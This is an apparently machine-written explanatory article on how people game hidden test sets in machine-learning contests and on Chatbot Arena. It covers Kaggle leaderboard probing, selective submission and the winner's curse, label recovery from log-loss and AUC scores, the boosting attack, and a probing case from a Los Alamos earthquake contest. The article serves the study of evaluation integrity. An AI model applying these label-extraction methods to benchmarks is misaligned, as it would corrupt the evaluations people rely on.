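# How competitors game hidden tests through leaderboard feedback and selective submission

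## What is a hidden test, and how can it be gamed without being seen?

A hidden test set is a collection of questions whose answers the organisers withhold from the people who build machine-learning systems. Sometimes the organisers withhold the questions too. A machine-learning model learns from example data, and a large enough model can memorise its examples, so high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of how it will do on new data. Organisers of competitions and of public rankings known as leaderboards therefore keep some data back and score every model on it.

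A score on hidden data is an estimate, and simple statistics show how good it is. Suppose a model would label 80% of all photographs of a certain kind correctly. Its score on a random sample of 1,000 such photographs has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 95 samples in 100 would give a score between 77.5% and 82.5%. Ten times as many photographs would cut the standard error to 0.4 points. The score is also fair, because chance raises it as often as it lowers it.

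All of this rests on a condition that *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) states formally. A model's average error on the test sample is a good approximation of its average error over the whole population the sample comes from, as long as the model does not depend on the sample. A model can come to depend on a test that nobody on the team has read if someone sees a score and changes the model because of it. Developers can also leave their models unchanged and publish scores selectively, which makes the ranking misleading even though every score in it is genuine.

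### A Kaggle-style competition

Kaggle is the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions. Roelofs and colleagues counted 1,461 competitions on it, active and completed. A company or other organisation supplies a dataset and a scoring rule. Competitors receive training items with their labels (the right answers) and test items without labels. A submission is a file with one prediction for every test item.

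Kaggle divides the test set into two parts and shuffles them together, so that competitors should not know which item belongs to which part. The server immediately scores each submission on both parts but shows only one score, which competitors can see on the public leaderboard throughout the contest. After the deadline, Kaggle releases the scores on the other part as the final leaderboard, which determines the winners. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement for the competitions that the company hosts.

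The public part is often about 30% of the test set. In *How Public and Private test set was split* (December 2025), Brainiac, a participant on the competition platform Zindi, quoted rules that put roughly 30% of the items in the public part and 70% in the final part. Of the four large Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues examine most closely, two used 30% almost exactly and one split its items in half. But the fourth, on speech recognition, put only 3,171 of its 158,536 items (2%) in the public part. For a model that is right nine times in ten, accuracy measured on 3,171 items has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so two teams that close together on the public leaderboard could easily finish in the opposite order.

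Organisers usually make the split at random, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of Packt's handbook for Kaggle competitors. They split by date when the task is to forecast a time series. In some competitions, Kaggle withholds the test questions as well as the answers.

Splitting the test set keeps competitors from getting feedback on the final part until it is too late to use it. Their submissions may have adapted to the public part, but hardly to the final one. The gap between a submission's two scores therefore roughly measures how far it has adapted to the public part, and Roelofs and colleagues use it this way.

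### Chatbot Arena

Kaggle's method needs an answer key, but much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a letter of condolence, has no correct answer. Chatbot Arena uses human preference instead. The research group LMSYS opened the site in the spring of 2023, and it now belongs to a company called Arena (formerly LMArena). A visitor types any question and receives answers from two language models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", before the site reveals the names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

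The Arena is a hidden test in a somewhat looser sense. Kaggle usually makes the questions public and keeps the answers secret, whereas the Arena has no answer sheet, and its questions don't exist until visitors type them. Developers can't memorise the questions in advance, but they can still enter several models and look at the results.

Turning votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, because a plain share of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength ξ_A and B has strength ξ_B, then

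P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

The ranking software looks for the strengths that would make the recorded votes most probable. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. In its first months the Arena used chess's Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry. It explains that most language models stay fixed once released, so the order of the votes should not matter, and that Bradley-Terry gives steadier ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty.

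The strengths themselves are small decimals, so the Arena rescales them to look like chess ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) quotes the site's own code, with a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting rating of 1000. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by what they build, spells out the same conversion: multiply the strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and add 1000. The result is the Arena score. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote between them is

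P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 10 points, 10^(−0.025) is 0.944, and 1/1.944 gives 51.4%. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 gives 64.0%. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a similar platform for image and video generators, uses the same example of a 100-point lead, with one model at 1200 and the other at 1100.

| Lead in points | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
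| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Over 1,000 votes, a 10-point lead amounts to about 14 extra wins, while luck alone typically moves the count by about 16. In rating points, the standard error after 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents of known rating is about 11. The Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model under two names, and the copies were rated 1052 and 1069.

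The Arena's ranking rule, set out by Chiang and colleagues, allows for this. A model drops one place for each rival whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, so models that the votes cannot separate can share a rank. The rule accounts for ordinary luck, but not for someone picking a score because it was lucky.

### Learning from the scores

The simplest way to learn about a hidden test from its scores is to change one answer and resubmit. Suppose a contest has 1,000 photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and 300 of them form the public part. A competitor's first submission scores 70.00%, which means 210 of the 300 are right. Without looking at the photograph, the competitor changes one answer from "cat" to "dog" and submits again. If the score changes, the photograph is in the public part. A rise to 70.33% means it shows a dog, and a fall to 69.67% means it shows a cat. If the score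 stays the same, the photograph is in the final part.

Suppose the competitor continues, keeping each change that raises the public score and undoing the rest. About one photograph in eleven is both in the public part and wrongly labelled, so about 330 submissions would yield 30 corrections. The public score would then be 80%, but the score on the final part would still be 70%, as would the model's accuracy on new photographs. Submitting to learn about the test rather than to predict well is called leaderboard probing, and competitors have much faster methods than this one.

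The ten-point gap in the example is a case of adaptive overfitting, which is a gap between test score and true performance that arises because earlier test scores influenced later submissions. A model may also do worse in use because the world has changed since the organisers collected the data, but Roelofs and colleagues exclude such failures from their definition.

The definition doesn't require bad intent either. A team that tries 200 settings of its model and builds on the ones that did well on the public leaderboard is using test scores to guide its work, just as the prober does, only less efficiently. Some of those settings did well because they suit the task and some because they happened to suit those 300 photographs, and the team can't tell which from the public score alone.

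### Choosing among the scores

The other channel requires no learning. Suppose a developer's model has a true Arena score of 1200. The developer enters ten identical copies under different code names, and each collects 1,000 votes, which gives the standard error of 11 points worked out above. Each copy is as likely to score above 1200 as below it, so the chance that at least one scores above is 1,023 in 1,024. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard errors too high, at roughly 1217. If the developer publishes only that result, the model appears about 17 points better than it is, even though every vote was real.

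The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true quality of whatever earned it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Singh and colleagues, who call it selection bias, prove a general version for independent scores with the same distribution. The highest of N scores is below a level x only if all N scores are. If one score is below x with probability F(x), all N are below x with probability F(x)^N, which is smaller whenever the outcome is uncertain. For any N of two or more, the highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to reach any such level, and its average is higher.

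Real developers usually enter variants of a model that differ in training or settings, rather than identical copies, and some variants are better than others. Releasing the top scorer is sensible, since it is more likely than the others to be the best. Its score is still inflated on average, because it probably won partly by luck. Votes that visitors cast after the choice remove that inflation. In the example, the winning copy's score would drift back towards 1200.

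The winner's curse can arise without selective submission. If a hundred equally good teams each submit once to a Kaggle contest, the leader's score on the public leaderboard will overstate how good its model is. With selective submission, one developer gets many chances at a lucky high score while a rival may get only one, and readers of the ranking cannot see how many chances each had.

The right fix depends on the channel. Publishing all ten results would fix the Arena example, because anyone could average them and get close to 1200. It would not help with the cat-and-dog competitor, whose later submissions already contain answers extracted from the test. In practice, a developer can use both channels. Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models. A developer who uses those data and scores to adjust the next variant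 has begun to adapt to the test as well as choose among results.

### Two meanings of "private"

The terms used in the two settings are easy to confuse. Kaggle calls its final leaderboard the "private leaderboard". It is private in that competitors cannot see it until it is too late to act on it, and its purpose is to guard against adaptive overfitting.

Private testing on the Arena hides some scores from the public rather than from developers. Under Arena's policy, a developer can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Once the model has enough votes, the Arena gives the developer the result and takes the model off the site. Developers may test several variants this way and see every score, but the leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so the public doesn't see the scores of unreleased variants. If a tested model is released, the Arena now marks its score as preliminary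 until it receives enough new votes after the release.

Developers need some way to choose between candidate models, and Arena argues that testing in the open lets real users influence the choice. Singh and colleagues also accept that private testing has valid uses, but they object to the freedom to withhold unfavourable scores. They say a few large companies, above all Meta before its Llama 4 release, could exploit that freedom under a policy the Arena had not stated. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

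## How can hidden labels be worked out from scores alone?

The cat-and-dog competitor changed one answer at a time and learned at most one label per submission. A single score can reveal all the labels if every possible set of labels would give the submission a different score, because the competitor can then search for the set that matches. Whether this works depends largely on how many values the score can take. Ten photographs of cats and dogs have 1,024 possible labelings, but accuracy on them can take only 11 values, so most scores fit many labelings. Other metrics, printed to five decimal places, can take millions of values.

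### Reading labels off a log-loss score

Many competitions ask for probabilities instead of plain answers and grade them by log-loss, also known as cross-entropy. For each item, the scoring software takes the probability that the submission gave to the correct class. The log-loss of the whole submission is

ℓ = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of items and pᵢ is the probability on the correct class of item i. Lower is better. A probability of 1 on the correct class costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Competitors choose the probabilities themselves, so they can decide in advance what each possible label will cost them.

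Whitehill (2018), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, illustrates this with a test of two items and three classes. For the first item the competitor submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and whatever is left over (0.135, 0.368 and 0.497). For the second the competitor submits e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder (0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981). The first item then costs 2 if it belongs to class 1, 1 if it belongs to class 2 and about 0.70 if it belongs to class 3. The second costs 8, 4 or about 0.02. Averaging the two costs gives nine possible scores:

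| | Second item: class 1 | Second item: class 2 | Second item: class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item: class 1 | 5.000 | 3.000 | 1.009 |
| First item: class 2 | 4.500 | 2.500 | 0.509 |
| First item: class 3 | 4.350 | 2.350 | 0.359 |

A score of 3 appears only once in the table, so it means the first item belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. The other eight scores are also unique, so this submission would have exposed both labels whatever they were.

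A real test has far too many labelings to list. Whitehill's algorithm therefore works through the items in batches, and each submission treats the items in three ways:

- Items whose labels the competitor already knows get a probability of almost 1 on the known label, and cost almost nothing.
- The m items in the current batch get specially chosen probabilities, as in the example.
- Every remaining item gets the same probability for each of the c classes. It costs ln c whatever its label is, which for three classes is about 1.10.

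The competitor knows what the first and last groups cost, and can subtract them from the total. If r items remain untouched, the average loss on the batch is

ℓ_batch = (n × ℓ − r × ln c) / m

A computer then tries all cᵐ labelings of the batch and picks the one whose loss is closest to this number. Those items join the known group in the next round. The competitor usually climbs the leaderboard along the way, because each submission includes every label found so far.

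### Why the batches stopped at six

Larger batches would need fewer submissions, but they also crowd more labelings into the same range of scores, which can leave two labelings with losses too close to distinguish from the printed score. In Whitehill's example with four items and three classes, one labeling has a loss of 1.18479 and a quite different one has 1.18488. A competitor who sees a score of 1.185 cannot tell which is right.

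Whitehill looked for probabilities that would give every possible labeling a clearly different loss. He drew about 10,000 sets of probabilities at random and kept the one whose two closest losses were furthest apart. For six items, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible labelings, the smallest gap in the best set was 0.00152. For seven items, which have 2,187 labelings, he never found a set whose smallest gap was above 0.0001.

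A little arithmetic shows why six was enough and seven was too many. A score printed to five decimals can be off by 0.000005. On a test of 512 items, the step from the overall score to the loss on a six-item batch multiplies that error by 512/6, which makes it about 0.0004. The competitor can still identify the right labeling as long as the error is less than half the gap. Half the gap was 0.00076 for six items and at most 0.00005 for seven. (Whitehill gives the largest error he met as 0.0061. That would have been too large for the attack to work, so it is probably a misprint for 0.00061.)

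Whitehill also proves an upper limit on the gap. Scoring software often raises probabilities of zero to a minimum such as 10⁻¹⁵, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The loss per item then lies between 0 and about 34.5, and the scores for all 3ᵐ labelings have to fit into that interval. Even if the scores were evenly spaced, the gap couldn't exceed 34.5/(3ᵐ − 1), which is 0.047 for six items, 0.016 for seven and 0.0006 for ten. Whitehill's gaps were far below these limits, so a better search might have allowed somewhat larger batches. But the batches would still have been small, because each extra item cuts the limit to about a third.

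### Fourth place without a model

In 2017, Whitehill tried the attack on the Intel and MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening competition, a Kaggle contest with $100,000 in prize money. Teams had to sort images of the cervix into three categories that affect the choice of treatment. In the first stage, Kaggle scored submissions by their log-loss on all 512 test images and let each competitor submit up to five times a day.

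His first two submissions probed one label each, to check that the code worked. The next 30 probed four labels each, and the rest probed six. After 98 rounds, or about 20 days' allowance, he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, without training a classifier or downloading the images. He ranked fourth of 848 on the leaderboard. Several others also had perfect scores, honestly or not, and Kaggle apparently ranked ties by submission time.

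In the second stage, Kaggle released a larger test set that included the old 512 images as a quarter of the total. The public leaderboard still used only those 512, so Whitehill kept his perfect score until the contest ended. Kaggle scored the whole set for the final ranking. Whitehill had submitted a probability of one third for every class on the new images, and he dropped to 225th.

That still placed him above some 600 competitors. His final log-loss would have been about 0.82 (three quarters of ln 3), against 1.10 for someone who predicted one third for every class. The difference came entirely from the quarter of the test set whose labels had already leaked. Under Kaggle's usual split, those labels would not have improved his final score.

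### When the score covers an unknown part of the test

Whitehill also adapted the attack to the usual arrangement, in which competitors don't know which items count towards the public score. The competitor first submits equal probabilities across the classes for every item except one. If the score is exactly ln c, where c is the number of classes, that item isn't public, and the competitor tries another. When a quarter of the items are public, finding one takes about four submissions on average.

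If an item does change the score, the competitor can also use the change to work out the size of the public part. Suppose there are three classes and the competitor gave the item's correct class a probability of 0.001. The item's log loss is then 6.91 instead of the usual 1.10. If 512 items count towards the score, the average rises by 5.81/512, or about 0.0113. With 1,024 items, it would rise by half as much. The competitor doesn't yet know which class is correct, so the algorithm tries every combination of class and size and keeps the one that fits the score best.

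The batches then work much as before, except that each item may also be absent from the public part, so four items with three classes have 4⁴ = 256 possibilities instead of 81. The competitor also keeps submitting equal probabilities for items whose labels are already found, then uses all the found labels in one final submission.

Whitehill tested this version only in simulation, on 2,048 items, 512 of them public. It needed 512 batches of four items, or more than three months at five submissions a day. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of decimals in the score. With five, the median run got every label right and the average was 94%. The median fell to 80% with four, 60% with three and 39% with one, compared with 33% for guessing. Many runs badly misjudged the size of the public part and still recovered most of the labels.

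### Random guesses and a majority vote

Accuracy is a much blunter metric than log-loss. On 4,000 items it has 4,001 possible values, which is not quite enough to distinguish 12 yes-or-no labels. No method could be sure of recovering all 4,000 labels in fewer than about 335 submissions. A competitor who is content to be right slightly more often than chance can use a very simple method instead, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call the boosting attack:

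1. Submit k files of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the files that score better than half.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept files give, and submit the result.

The competitor doesn't need to look at the data or know which items are in the public part. The attack works because a random file that scores above half agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. Each file's advantage is tiny, but it adds up across many files, while the files' errors are mostly unrelated and tend to cancel.

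The size of the gain follows from the statistics of coin flips. Let the public part have n labels. A random file gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). A normally distributed quantity lies on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, so the files that beat one half have an average accuracy of

1/2 + 0.40/√n

About k/2 files survive. On any one public item, the correct answer therefore gets, on average, (k/2) × 0.40/√n votes more than half the total. Chance typically moves the vote count by √(k/2)/2. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.56 × √(k/n), which is the number of standard deviations by which the correct answer leads. For small values, the normal curve turns this into a probability of being right of about

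1/2 + 0.225 × √(k/n)

A competitor might submit 400 files of random guesses, each scored on 4,000 public binary labels, and keep the roughly 200 that score above 50%. The standard deviation of one score is 0.79 percentage points, so the kept files average 50.63%. On each public item, the correct answer gets on average about 1.26 votes more than half from these files, while chance typically moves the count by about 7. A majority vote of the files is then right on 57.1% of the public items. It is right on only 50% of the items in the final part, because no score depended on those labels.

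The vote's seven-point gain is large compared with the alternatives. The best single file among the 400 would score only about 52.3%, by luck. If a third of all test items were public, a competitor who started from random answers and changed one per submission would reach about 51.7%. The vote does better because each random file's score depends on all 4,000 labels at once. The competitor could raise the result to about 60% by reversing every answer in the files that scored below half and including those files in the vote. The gain grows only with the square root of the number of submissions. Without the reversed files, 1,600 submissions would bring the public score to about 64%.

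Blum and Hardt prove more generally that if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, the attack beats one half by at least a constant times √(k/n) with probability 2/3. For 4,000 labels, this allows an error of 0.0158, so scores rounded to the nearest percentage point would be accurate enough. Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001 at the time, which is precise enough for a public part of up to ten billion items.

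They also ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which 4,000 were public, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The public score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at one half. Their paper proposes the Ladder mechanism as a defence against such attacks.

The attack is weaker when there are more than two classes. If each of 4,000 images belongs to one of 1,000 categories, a random file gets about four right, give or take two, and nearly all its votes are wasted. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves limits on how far any such attack can raise a score, given the number of submissions, items and classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settles how much overfitting is possible in this setting. The first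 paper's theory assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels, but real competitors have a working model that rules out most classes for most images. The paper's experiments also use a good model to narrow down the labels.

A team can also run something like this attack by accident. Averaging several models is a standard way to improve predictions. If the team averages only the models that scored well on the public leaderboard, some of the improvement it sees will come from the same voting effect.

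### An estimate for the Heritage Health Prize

Hardt applied the idea to the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool. Its labels were numbers, so random yes-or-no answers would not work. Hardt instead started from two sets of predictions and made mixtures of them, flipping a coin for each item to choose which set's prediction to use. He kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two originals. For each item, he then used the prediction from whichever set the majority of the kept mixtures had used.

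Within about 700 submissions, the public score improved from 0.462311 to 0.451868 (lower is better), which would have moved a competitor from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. One real team had made 671 submissions, so that number was feasible, but reaching first place took many more.

Hardt simulated this attack after the contest had ended. He did not have the true labels, so he modelled what they might look like from information that Kaggle had released, and he warned readers not to treat the numbers as definitive. The simulation makes it plausible that a blind attack could have climbed 140 places, but the exact ranks depend on his model. The attack would not have affected the prize money, which depended on the final leaderboard.

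### Scores that depend only on order

For yes-or-no questions, many contests score submissions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the submission gives the positive item the higher number. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gets 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so a competitor can't make one item count for more by giving it an extreme probability, as the log-loss attack does.

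A single AUC score can reveal every label in a small test set. Whitehill (2016), in *Exploiting an Oracle That Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives the example of four items with predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and an AUC of 0.75. With one positive and three negatives, or the reverse, there would be three positive-negative pairs, and the AUC would be a multiple of 1/3. So there must be two of each, which makes four pairs, with exactly one in the wrong order. Of the six ways to choose two positives, only the first and third items fit. A perfect AUC of 1 would tell the competitor less, because three different labelings produce it.

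On larger tests, a competitor whose model is already very good can be certain of a few labels. In Whitehill's example, the competitor knows that the test has 45 negative and 55 positive items. These form 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs of one negative and one positive, and an AUC of 0.985 means that about 37 pairs are ranked in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, it would rank below at least 38 negatives, which is too many wrong pairs, so all seven must be negative. By the same argument, the 17 highest-ranked items must all be positive.

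Such a competitor had probably ranked most of those 24 items correctly anyway. Knowing their labels for certain is still useful, for instance if the competitor adds the items to the training data or a later contest reuses them.

A third method, which doesn't require knowing the totals, is to list every labeling that fits the reported AUC, weight each by its probability under the competitor's model, and average them into new predictions. In Whitehill's simulation with 16 items, this improved the AUC slightly. But 16 items have only 65,536 possible labelings, and the method soon becomes unworkable on larger tests because, as Whitehill proves, the number of labelings that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test. By his formula, at least 4 × 10¹⁷ labelings of 400 items fit an AUC of 0.75.

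A larger test isn't always safer than a smaller one, even though the number of labelings that match a given AUC grows in the long run. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) gives a way to count these labelings exactly and finds that their number can fall as a test grows, until the test reaches a certain size. Both of these AUC studies assume that the competitor sees the exact AUC, as a fraction, for the whole test set. A rounded score on an unknown part of the test would be much harder to use.

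These limits apply to a single AUC score, and repeated submissions remove them. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* that a later attack by Whitehill recovers every label with at most two submissions per item. They also point out that organisers who report two metrics reveal more than either metric would alone. For three items with predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, neither the AUC nor the log-loss identifies the labels in every case, but the two together always do, even at two significant digits.

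### All the labels from one noisy score

Whitehill found his probabilities by random search. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, construct them from prime numbers, and in principle need only one submission for a test of any size. Their example has five yes-or-no items, assigned the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. For an item with prime p, the competitor submits p/(p + 1) as the probability that the label is 1, which gives 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. The probability given to the correct label is then p/(p + 1) if that label is 1 and 1/(p + 1) if it is 0.

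Only the numerators depend on the labels, so the product of the denominators is always 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. The competitor can use the log-loss to calculate the product of the five probabilities that the submission gave to the correct labels. Multiplying this by 6,912 gives the product of the primes whose items have label 1. For example, if the log-loss is 0.74701, then 6,912 × e^(−5 × 0.74701) is 165, to the nearest whole number. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11 and no other set of primes has that product, the second, third and fifth labels are 1 and the others are 0.

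Numerical precision again limits this method. On an ordinary computer, a single submission recovered every label for tests of up to 10 items, but failed completely beyond 47. By splitting the test into batches of five, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 labels of a collection of film reviews from 5,000 scores, with about a twentieth of a second of computing. But those scores had the machine's full precision. If a score for 25,000 items were rounded to five decimals, the total loss would be uncertain by 0.125 either way, and some products of these primes would be impossible to tell apart.

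The same study shows that a competitor can recover the labels even if the organisers add random noise to the score, provided the competitor knows the maximum size of the noise. Noise would spoil the prime factors, so the competitor spaces the possible scores further apart. If the noise never exceeds τ in either direction, a gap of more than 2τ between the scores of any two labelings is enough, because the reported score is then always closest to the score of the true labeling.

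Powers of two provide the spacing, because every set of them has a different sum. Suppose there are three items and the noise is at most 0.1. The construction gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.789 and 0.933 that the labels are 1. The eight possible labelings then have these log-losses:

| Labels | Log-loss | Labels | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.779 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.900 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.559 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.681 |
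| 0, 1, 0 | 1.340 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.461 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.120 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.241 |

Neighbouring scores are 0.22 apart, so if the true labels are 1, 0, 1 and the organisers report 0.75 instead of 0.681, the nearest entry is still the correct labelling.

The same recipe works for any number of items and any amount of noise, but only with arithmetic of unlimited precision. The odds that the competitor must submit grow so fast that, for 20 items and noise of 0.1, the odds on the last item would have about a million digits. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that every single-submission attack of this kind needs numbers that grow this way. The competitor's computer also has to compare the score with every possible labeling. In their experiments on an ordinary machine, one score was enough to recover 12 labels when the noise was at most 0.01, 8 when it was at most 0.1 and 6 when it was at most 1. With more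 submissions, each aimed at a few labels, they recovered whole test sets despite the noise.

In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extend the result to more than two classes and to several other loss functions. For squared error, their method works only if there is no noise. They also show how to build the attack into a neural network, so a contest that accepts only working models, not files of predictions, could still be vulnerable. In every version, the attacker must know the number of test items and an upper bound on the noise, and the score must cover all the labels.

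A floor on probabilities is a serious obstacle to the single-score attack on a large test. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, one yes-or-no label can change the total loss by at most about 34.5, which is less than 0.009 when averaged over 4,000 items. If the noise can shift the score by as much as 0.01 in either direction, no single submission is guaranteed to reveal even one label, although it may still reveal one by chance.

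## What has repeated submission done to real competitions?

In 2019 a team used leaderboard probing to take first place on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle contest with some 4,500 teams. One member explained the method in *How to LB probe on Kaggle*, an article in Towards Data Science. The contest came from Los Alamos National Laboratory and was about predicting laboratory earthquakes. A machine drives a steel block between two layers of glass beads, which stick and slip roughly as a geological fault does, while a sensor records the vibrations. Competitors received 2,624 segments of the recording, each about 0.038 seconds long, and had to predict how many seconds remained before the next slip.

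The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth, in seconds. *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' paper, reports that each team could submit twice a day and that the public leaderboard used 13% of the segments. Kaggle did not disclose which segments those were or exactly how many.

### Finding the public segments

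The team started with constant predictions. Predicting 10 seconds for every segment gave an error of 5.982, and predicting 20 seconds gave 15.982. The error rose by exactly 10, which can happen only if no public segment had a true value above 10 seconds.

Next, the team predicted 10 for everything except 60 random segments, for which it predicted 10,000. Each of the 60 that happened to be public would add 9,990 to the total error. The score came back as 293.051, which is 287.069 higher than before. If h of the 60 segments were public, and the public part had N segments in all, then

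9,990 × h / N = 287.069

so N is 34.8 times h. N also has to be a whole number close to 13% of 2,624, which is 341. Nine public segments would make N 313.2 and eleven would make it 382.8. Ten makes it 348, so the public part had 348 segments.

With that number, the team could test 30 segments per submission. It predicted 10 for all the others, and for the 30 it used

prediction for segment i = 10 + 0.348 × 2^i

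If segment i is public, its error rises by 0.348 × 2^i. The scoring software divides the total by 348, so the score rises by 2^i thousandths. If the segment belongs to the final part, the score doesn't change. Each combination of public segments gives a different sum of powers of two, so the total rise identifies them. For example, if the segments are numbered from zero and the score is 6.019, it is 37 thousandths above 5.982. Since 37 = 32 + 4 + 1, segments 0, 2 and 5 are public and the other 27 are not. Because the added error doubles with each segment, the team's prediction for the last segment in each batch was a slip in about six years, although the real slip was seconds away.

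Covering all 2,624 segments this way took 88 submissions, which at two a day meant 44 days.

### Finding the values

About a month before the deadline, someone reported on the contest forum that the data probably came from an experiment in a published article. A figure in the article matched the training data and continued for another 108 seconds, which were apparently the source of the test segments. The training data ended 9.76 seconds before a slip, so the test data should begin about 9.72 seconds before it.

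The team checked this by submitting 13 constant predictions, from 0 to 10. Raising a constant guess slightly increases the error on every segment whose true value lies below it and reduces the error on every segment above. The scores therefore show how the true values are distributed. In the public part, there were about twice as many segments per second of remaining time below 4.5 seconds as between 4.5 and 9.72. The team concluded that the public part consisted of two unbroken countdowns to a slip, one starting at 9.72 seconds and the other at 4.5. A little arithmetic shows how well this fits:

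| Prediction for every segment | Actual score | Score expected from two countdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.017 | 4.03 |
| 4.5 | 2.379 | 2.38 |
| 9.72 | 5.702 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 5.982 | 5.97 |

The team now had a list of 348 segments and a good approximation of their true values, but didn't know which value belonged to which segment. Changing one segment at a time would have taken another 348 submissions, so the team used integer programming, a technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions.

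The program had a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a segment with a value, 121,104 in all. It had to match segments and values one to one. Every submission with a known score added another condition, that the distances between its predictions and the assigned values had to add up to 348 times the score, give or take rounding. Many assignments satisfied all the conditions, so the program looked for the most probable one according to a conventional model the team had trained on the earthquake data.

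The team submitted the resulting assignment, which according to the program could have been perfectly correct, with a score of 0. The actual score showed how far off the assignment was, and the team added that score as a condition for the next run, which took several hours.

The team also got conditions from other people's submissions. Kaggle competitors often publish notebooks containing their code, and the team downloaded 261 submissions with known scores from such notebooks. By the end, the program used 353 scored submissions, only 92 of them the team's own. The team stopped adding other people's submissions because the program could already predict the scores of 95% of new ones to within 0.02.

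The first assignment scored 1.641. The fourth scored 1.304, better than the team's best conventional model, and the tenth took first place with 1.231. The team had time for only 17 such submissions, and the best scored 1.080. Johnson and colleagues also give 1.080 as the public leader's score on the day before the contest closed.

### What carried over to the final part

The winning team, The Zoo, had an error of 2.265 on the final part. It never led the public leaderboard and rose 355 places at the end. The account in Towards Data Science does not give the probing team's final rank. Johnson and colleagues describe the methods of the five prize-winning teams, and none involves working out public labels from scores.

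Most of the gap between public and final scores was there from the start, though Johnson and colleagues call it a telltale sign of overfitting. Six days into the contest, when no team could have made many more than a dozen submissions, the leader's public score was already 1.396. The public part was easier. Its true values never exceeded 9.72 seconds, and if it did consist of two countdowns, a constant guess of about 3.6 seconds would have scored roughly 2.26 on it, as good as the winner's result on the final part. The organisers also point out that the layer of beads thinned during the experiment, so a model that suited one stretch of the recording could fail on another.

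The 348 values the team was trying to recover included no answers for the final part, but some of its other discoveries could have helped there, because both parts came from one continuous experiment. If the two public countdowns were the first and last stretches of the test recording, as the team suspected, the final part was the roughly 94 seconds in between. A competitor could then use the published figure to estimate how long the earthquake cycles in that stretch were, and train on similar ones. The runner-up, a physicist competing as JunKoda, adjusted the training data using published figures of the experiment, which required no probing.

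The Zoo also used the test data without relying on scores. It trained on the parts of the training data whose statistical features most resembled those of the unlabelled test segments. Johnson and colleagues call this a form of data snooping, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set (data for tuning a model).

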